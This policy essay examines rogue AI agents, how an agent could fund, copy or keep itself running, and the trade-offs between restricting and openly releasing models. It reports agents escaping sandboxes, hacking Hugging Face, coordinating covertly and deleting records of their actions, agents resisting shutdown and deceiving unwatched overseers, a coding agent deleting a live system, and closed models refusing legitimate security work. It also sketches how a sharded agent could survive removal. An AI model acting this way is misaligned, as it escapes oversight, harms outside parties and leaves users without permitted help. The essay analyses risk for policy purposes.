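An agent can run on a company's model, which somebody has to pay for, or on its own copy of an open-weight model. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. It notes that anyone can currently buy access to commercial models under a pseudonym, so an agent would not have to steal a model to keep running. But the most capable models run through a small number of cloud providers, which can close an account. An agent with its own copy avoids that risk but has to find hardware.

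The cost of running an agent depends on how capable it needs to be. A small open-weight model can run on one high-end graphics processor, which would cost about $22,000 a year at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. Heavy use of the best agents costs far more. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices, or nearly $900,000 a year at that rate.

There is some evidence that agents can obtain money or computing power. In December 2025, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

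Criminals have since tried to make this a business. The security company Symantec found an agent, which it called Skynet, whose instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The agent stole passwords and computing power and mined cryptocurrency at its victims' expense. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that Symantec concluded the agent was designed to sustain itself, with each break-in able to pay for the next. This is the closest known case to an agent that funds itself. But Symantec doesn't say how many victims the agent compromised, so it may never have covered its costs, and it was working for people who wanted the proceeds.

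### Copying itself

In 2025, Black and colleagues published a benchmark of the skills an AI model would need to replicate on its own. According to a summary by Bollinger and colleagues, the leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. Black and colleagues thought models could gain the full ability within a few generations.

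In a test from May 2026, Palisade Research, an American group, told models to break into computers and start a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33% (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). Live Science reports that within the previous 12 months, Anthropic's best models had succeeded in 6% of attempts and OpenAI's in none. In one run, a small Chinese open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread across computers in four countries in under three hours after a single prompt.

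However, Claude and GPT installed Qwen models rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights are private. The two Qwen models that Min describes succeeded in only 33% and 19% of their attempts to copy themselves. A closed model that spread this way would therefore leave behind a less capable successor, which would be worse at making the next copy.

Palisade had also planted security flaws in all the target computers, so the 81% success rate is a poor guide to how far copies would spread on the internet. The spread depends on how many new copies each one makes before somebody removes it. Palisade didn't measure how many machines a copy could try in that time, or what share of them would be suitable, with both a flaw it could exploit and a powerful enough processor. If a copy could try 20 machines and one in 50 were suitable, an 81% success rate on those would give about 0.3 new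 copies per copy. A hundred copies would then produce about 32, those would produce about 10, and the agent would soon die out. If one machine in 10 were suitable, each copy would make about 1.6 new ones, and the number would grow until suitable machines ran out or defenders reacted.

Size is another obstacle to self-replication. The files in the Palisade test came to about 119 gigabytes, and security specialists told Live Science that moving that much data across a monitored network would look suspicious. One of them, Jeff Watkins, considered self-replication infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos because of the computing resources it would need.

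### Resisting shutdown

In laboratory tests, models have acted to prevent a shutdown. Bollinger and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to save it from deletion, and deceived their overseers when monitoring seemed to be off. METR studied whether agents inside the leading AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without the company's knowledge or approval. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* reports that METR found the agents could start limited rogue deployments, but that these would not survive a thorough investigation.

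The most serious known incident fits that finding. In summer 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with some of their safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that isolated them, then broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) describes them as "hyperfocused" on this narrow goal.

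Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the agents had used an internal software store as a message board to coordinate without human direction. They ran code inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed on 19 July. Kommersant's timeline of such incidents, *Как ИИ выходил из-под контроля за последний год* (2026), says the agents had been expanding their access since 12 May and had deleted or altered some records of their actions.

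The agents went unnoticed for weeks, which is worrying. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, and OpenAI could then deactivate the unreleased model that had carried out most of it. The agents had reached outside systems but still depended on their developer's computers.

Experts disagree about whether to call these agents rogue. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security researcher Alan Woodward says the agent did what it was asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task. This dispute matters less for the danger from ideological groups, because a group that released an agent on purpose would give it a destructive goal at the start. The agent would then need only the persistence that these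 models showed in pursuing a test score.

### Ways to affect the world

Agents have affected outsiders mostly through software, and sometimes through the people who use it. Kommersant reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking task 122 times, agents left the test environment in 10 runs and took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. It registered fake accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to insert malicious code into public projects and tried to trick real programmers into approving it. In a separate test, a Claude model published a malicious software package that reached 15 real computers.

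METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An agent can also cause disruption without escaping a test environment. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025. Instead, it deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage.

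These incidents did limited damage, and none gave an agent power over anyone. An agent would not need a body to do more damage, since software controls electricity switching, dams and refrigeration. But such attacks are hard. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* describes a December 2025 attack on Poland's electricity grid that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. The attack failed, even though Britain and EU countries say Russia's FSB, a state security service, was behind it.

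### Agents that do most of the work for people

Agents have been most effective as attackers when people directed them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

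A year later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked increase since September 2026 in attacks that used AI agents. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attackers combined security-testing software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks took down some services and breached some systems. The flaws they exploited were already known, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

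In its annual review, the NCSC expects AI to expand the use of existing methods more than it produces new ones. It also says the people directing cyber operations remain important to them, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Британська розвідка назвала Росію та Китай головними кіберзагрозами*. In the NCSC's pessimistic scenario for 2028, powerful AI tools reach inexperienced attackers as well as state hackers.

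An agent that can do 90% of an operation is therefore still far from able to run one alone. In the Chinese campaign, humans did little of the work, but they chose the targets and decided when to move from one stage to the next. Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered them, which cut off the agents at once. The operators could look for another model, but an agent without operators would have needed a replacement ready before the ban.

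### Military agents that nobody can recall

A state could supply much of what an AI agent lacks. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that armed forces will build agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and may be unable to recall them.

The paper first explains why a state would want an AI agent that could shut down a rival's power, fuel or water. Such an agent would be a strong threat, particularly for a country that can't afford nuclear weapons. It could also retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. The paper argues that states that fear falling behind would deploy these agents before testing them properly. An agent might then escape during development, or spread beyond its target after launch.

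An AI-guided drone that escapes control stops when it runs out of fuel or ammunition, but software has no such limit and can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar add that an agent could split its model across many machines and store each part several times. If the model is split across ten machines that are each available 90% of the time, the whole model is available only 35% of the time. Storing each part on three machines raises that to 99%. Removing a few machines would achieve little, because the agent could restore the missing parts elsewhere, and defenders could never be sure they had found every part.

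One objection is that agents are too brittle for this, since they fail in unfamiliar situations and an enemy will try to deceive them. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because their traffic follows standard formats. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage, though neither could adapt. These cases are good evidence that a crude attack can do great harm, but weaker evidence about persistence. Each program was only a few hundred kilobytes and could run on an ordinary office computer, whereas a more capable agent would need far better hardware. A researcher also halted most of WannaCry's spread within days by registering a web address he had found in its code, though a more capable agent might not have such a weakness.

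Another objection is that such large files would give the agent away. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without timely detection, and that an agent could install full copies only on idle, powerful machines. This is a fair answer about moving the files, but running the model is harder to hide, because it occupies expensive processors while the agent runs, and their owner may want to use them. Dubber and Lazar also concede that a model spread over distant machines would be slow, and in 2025 they thought a resilient version was probably a few years away.

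They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. If a state built one, an ideological group might get it without developing its own. The agent could leak, as attack tools from the US National Security Agency did when hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers published them, and criminals soon used those tools. A government might also give an agent to an armed group in order to deny responsibility for an attack.

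### The gap between working for someone and lasting alone

OpenAI's agents chose their own route into Hugging Face, but they ran on computers that OpenAI owned and could turn off. Skynet's makers designed it to support itself with what it took from its victims, but they built it to make money for themselves. An independent agent would need the skill of OpenAI's agents and an income like Skynet's, and it would have to keep both while the people it was harming looked for it.

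*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into systems and breaking out of containment from full escape. AI agents have done the first two, but Sourbut still considered full escape hypothetical in October 2026. No known agent released for ideological reasons has escaped in this sense. ChaosGPT, the best-known agent with an openly destructive goal, may have been a joke.

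The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that none exist. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an agent running entirely on private hardware leaves very few traces for outsiders to find. The lack of known cases is better evidence that no such agent has become powerful, because an agent that spends money, takes over computers and attacks infrastructure would be much harder to miss.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (November 2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet judged that AI did not yet let small groups seriously threaten a society's survival, but warned that this might be true only of the technology of the time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet might be only six to 12 months away, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026).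 Amodei made this forecast while calling for slower development, and security researchers quoted in the same article blame the summer's incidents on careless containment rather than unusually capable AI.

A group that only wants destruction might not need an agent that keeps running for long. NotPetya did most of its damage within days, and OpenAI's agents had about ten weeks before anyone stopped them.

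## Restricting or releasing AI: measures that reduce one danger and may raise the other

Keeping capable models away from ideological groups would be the surest way to stop them from releasing a dangerous agent. But if only a few companies or governments have such models, a leader who controls those few could use AI that nobody else can match to make himself very hard to remove. Letting anyone download the models would take away that advantage, but it would also give violent groups access.

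Restricting AI models helps only the people who hold them. American companies have the strongest models, so tight restrictions would do little for the ruler of Belarus but could do a lot for an American president who wanted to stay in office unlawfully. Open release helps the powerful as well as the weak, because a security service can download a model as easily as a dissident can and is more likely to own the computers to run it.

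### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for more control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

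In his main example, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would only make people wonder what the secret was, and no government could confiscate all the glass. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

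Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nobody can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

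Bostrom arrives at preventive policing by ruling out the alternatives. Censoring a dangerous discovery only delays its spread, because other people will rediscover it. Restricting materials fails if they are already everywhere, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter people who don't care what happens to them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is this indifferent, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Preventive policing would require states to watch everyone closely enough to intercept anybody who started preparing an attack.

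Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings, and if something looks suspicious, an officer watches the video and can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the world for less than 1% of global output.

Such a system would face a far worse calibration dilemma than an ordinary police state. At the error rates of the imaginary city's strict setting, it would wrongly flag 800,000 people worldwide and miss 4,000 of the 8,000 dangerous ones. At the loose setting's error rates, it would wrongly flag 80 million people and still miss 800 dangerous ones, which would be too many if each of them could destroy a city.

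Bostrom's tags might lead to fewer mistakes, since they would show what a person is doing instead of predicting what the person might do, and an officer could quickly clear up many false alarms. That is plausible for someone assembling a bomb, but less so for someone writing an attack program, which looks much like any other programming. The cell in Yemen disguised its work well enough to get past Claude's safeguards, and the same methods might fool an officer.

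### Powers that outlast the emergency

The obvious objection is that a government would keep such powers after the emergency and use them for other purposes. Bostrom quotes a warning that an architecture of surveillance would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. He accepts that building the system risks "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use it that way. But he thinks the system might have to be built in advance, because a dangerous discovery could be misused within hours or days.

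He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by removing the need for a hasty and more dangerous one during a crisis. This works only if the safeguards survive the crisis, because otherwise a frightened government will already have the cameras in place. There is reason to doubt that safeguards would last, since police in several countries already use databases that officials built for other purposes.

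Preventive policing would also have to be worldwide, because a single country that refused could shelter the person who destroys everyone else. Bostrom notes that, in theory, one superpower could achieve this if it were strong enough to impose the system on the rest. But a world under total surveillance with no independent rival states is close to the conditions that could make a totalitarian regime permanent. Preventive policing could therefore produce the most extreme form of the top-down danger, and whether it is worth that risk depends on how likely a black ball is.

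Critics question how likely Bostrom's scenario is. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development isn't inevitable. According to a summary of his *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to "easy nukes" and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The point about motives doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, which requires only a few such people, but it does matter for weaker technologies. If an attack takes a skilled team and a year of work, it may not happen when only one person in a million is willing.

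Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories. Closely monitored companies could also make DNA to order, so that customers wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. These measures cover fewer threats, but they don't require the state to watch everybody.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Any plan to deny AI to violent groups has to account for open-weight models, which they can already download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

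In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in hacking ability, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That estimate used an earlier model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The table adds estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and a third from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

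| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

Raschka's figure depends on the day he measured it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. All the estimates compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best AI in existence is probably longer.

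A few months can make a large difference while AI is improving this fast. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model three months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one six and a half months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long. This lag is a serious handicap for an attacker facing a defender who has the newest model, but it does not protect against attacks that the older model can already carry out.

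Hardware adds a further delay for poor groups. Tom's Hardware reports that the files of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI processors. Renting 64 processors would cost about $27,000 a week, assuming $2.50 an hour each. A sect might be able to afford that, but it would have to rent from a company that could ask for identification. Models small enough for a home computer are weaker, though Epoch AI found in 2025 that they matched the performance of the leading models within a year or less.

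Restricting access can therefore delay violent groups by months, or perhaps a year if they have only home computers, but it can't keep a capability from them for good. Generous and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory judged in 2025 that preventing access "seems impossible at the moment", partly because the United States can't control what other countries release. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think they can confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

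Zvi's *On Kimi K3* rejects some people's conclusion that developers of closed models might as well drop their precautions, comparing it to releasing a bigger genie because a smaller one is already out of the bottle. He is right wherever the newest closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can. AISI treats the months by which open models lag behind closed ones as time for defenders to repair weaknesses, using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The benefit of this lag depends on how much defenders do in that time.

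### Limits on open release

The strongest case for openness is that the people most at risk from their governments can use an open-weight model without anyone's permission or knowledge. An exiled journalist with 100,000 leaked police files could search them with a model on her own computer, without sending them to a company that might keep a record. No company could later withdraw the model because a government complained. AISI also lists cheaper use, adaptation to special tasks and some kinds of safety research as benefits.

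Open models also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain that closed models refuse legitimate security work, or quietly do it worse than before. They work for a company that sells AI security testing, so they have direct experience of the problem but also an interest in cheap models. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and other companies urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells chips to people who run those models.

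The strongest argument for restriction is that release is permanent. If a published model turns out to help people make a virus, its developer can do nothing about the copies. Safeguards on open models are also weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objecting in a joint British and American assessment.

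A ban on open releases in one country would do little to stop violent groups. If the United States had imposed one in 2026, Ergo would have disappeared, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, the stronger model, would have stayed online. Citizens would have relied more on Chinese models, which often refuse to help organise a petition in a Chinese city, so the ban would have spread Chinese censorship more than it improved public safety.

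Moonshot tried a compromise with K3.1 Pro, removing hacking-related material from its training while keeping general programming skills. The company said it didn't want to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the removal, so it failed about twice as often. It still scored higher than its predecessor.

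Removal is harder to undo than refusal training, which anyone with the weights can often reverse easily. Because the model never learned the material, a user would have to find it and teach it to the model. The drop in Moonshot's test was probably small because breaking into software draws on the same skills as writing it. Removal should work better where the danger comes from specific facts, such as how to make a particular virus more infectious.

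Ordinary citizens lose little when developers remove hazardous material from training data, but volunteers who repair software lose some of the help that Moonshot says open models give them. A security service with its own hackers and training data would be barely affected. The political risk lies in who decides what counts as hazardous. China's rules already make companies screen illegal content out of training data, and a developer can remove accounts of a massacre in the same way as a recipe for nerve gas. A law that required removal would need a short, public list of subjects and a court that could remove subjects from it.

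### Identity checks and monitoring by providers

Providers of closed models can monitor their users, which is how Anthropic discovered the Yemeni rocket cell. It did so too late to stop the cell from building its simulation software, but it would not have discovered the cell at all if the members had used an open-weight model on their own machines.

Identity checks would make it harder for a banned user to come back under another name. They would also push careful users towards open models, as has already happened among Islamic State supporters. But *Guardrails Under Test* notes that people often run open-weight models through a cloud provider, and that a small group has little choice but to do so with the largest ones. Checking who rents 64 processors would therefore cover some users whom the model's developer can't see.

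The same records would be very useful to an authoritarian government. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and sometimes politics, so a provider that knows its users' names holds a detailed file on each of them. The Stasi would have needed several informers to compile such a file. China already requires AI services to verify identities. Even in a democracy, a later government could demand records that an earlier one promised never to access.

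Providers could reduce this risk by checking identities only for dangerous work. A student who wants help with an essay could stay anonymous, while someone who wants detailed help with engineering viruses would have to show that she works in a suitable laboratory. Providers could also delete harmless conversations quickly. These measures would leave far less for a secret police to seize, but they give up some security, since a patient attacker can put a plan together from questions that each look harmless, as the GAO's investigators did.

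### Export controls

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using American chips in data centres abroad without importing them. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

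Because Moonshot makes the best open-weight model, the rule could also slow down violent groups. If an open model is two months behind at release and falls another month behind every month, the lag would reach about eight months with releases every six months, and 14 months with yearly releases. This assumes that nobody else publishes a better open model in the meantime, though several companies would probably try.

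Chip controls may weaken both an authoritarian government and the groups that rely on open models. But they concentrate AI in the United States, where a president or the head of an AI company could misuse it. Rival states are one of the main obstacles to a permanent regime, and chip controls that worked too well would remove one such rival. People in other countries would also wait longer for free models.

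Chip controls do less against surveillance, which needs fewer chips. Police in the Moscow metro continued to detain people after Nvidia left Russia. Kembery's *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) explains that controlling AI through computing power works because large clusters of chips are expensive and hard to hide. The method gets weaker as models get smaller. The paper cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, a developer would need less than 1% of the original amount after five years.

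Controls on surveillance systems are aimed at repression by governments. They hardly affect the danger from violent groups, which have no use for a citywide camera network, and they don't take AI away from citizens. In 2019 the United States put Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese surveillance companies on a trade blacklist over their part in the repression in Xinjiang, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to them. Since 2021 the European Union has been able to require a licence for cyber-surveillance equipment that a buyer might use for repression. However, a government can buy elsewhere. The blacklist limits what Hikvision can buy from American companies, but it doesn't stop Hikvision selling cameras to other governments.

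In October 2026, China published its own draft rules, which would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, The Indian Express reports. The rules' effect on violent groups would depend heavily on whether posting a model's weights online counts as an export.

### Limits on what governments may do with a company's AI

A company can also refuse to let a government use its AI for certain purposes. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department had a public dispute over such a refusal. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in February it gave Anthropic a deadline to agree.

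Dario Amodei refused in a public statement. He argued that the law hadn't kept up with AI, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He also said that current models weren't reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a person involved. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in doing either, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations.

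When the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

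Anthropic's refusal worked somewhat like an officer refusing an order, which is the check on rulers that AI could remove. It is a weaker check because a government can replace a supplier faster than an army. The limit also came more from the terms of use than from the model, since Claude models readily marked military targets in Vals AI's later tests.

The Pentagon's argument also has merit. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that could stop a military operation would hold the kind of power people worry about when only a few control AI. A law against AI-assisted mass surveillance would better address both sides' concerns, since it would bind every supplier and come from an elected legislature. Amodei argued that no adequate law existed yet.

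Open release removes this check. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no supplier to refuse it, and nobody outside can see what it is doing. Openness therefore also puts at risk the people it is supposed to protect.

### Measures that could serve both aims

Audits of how the state uses AI reduce the top-down danger without helping violent groups. Suppose a police force makes 10,000 facial recognition searches a month and 1% of them are improper, such as searches for an officer's former girlfriend or a minister's critic. An auditor who examined 300 searches at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one improper search. But she would recognise it only if the records showed the officer's reason for it, and American police using Flock's cameras often give reasons too vague to check.

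Bostrom suggests building such limits into the surveillance system. Under "structured transparency", several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system ran, and each official would see only the information needed for their decision. For example, a court might have to approve a search before the software revealed a name. He thinks this may be technically possible but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. It would protect people best in a country where the courts are already independent, because a ruler who appoints the judges and auditors controls all the permissions.

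Stronger defences against attack do not require secrecy about AI or surveillance of the public. Better air filters and disease monitoring would protect people from a virus whether or not its maker had used AI. Generous and colleagues compare this approach to traditional civil defence, and suggest a distributed system for delivering countermeasures quickly if chemical or biological weapons become easy to make. They warn that governments have always been reluctant to spend money on threats that may never occur.

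In software, the most urgent defence may be delivering repairs faster. When Mozilla's programmers fix a flaw in Firefox, the repair is visible in the published code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Restricting closed models would not have prevented this. Shortening the wait between the published repair and the update would give attackers less time and protect dissidents' laptops as well as those of government ministries.
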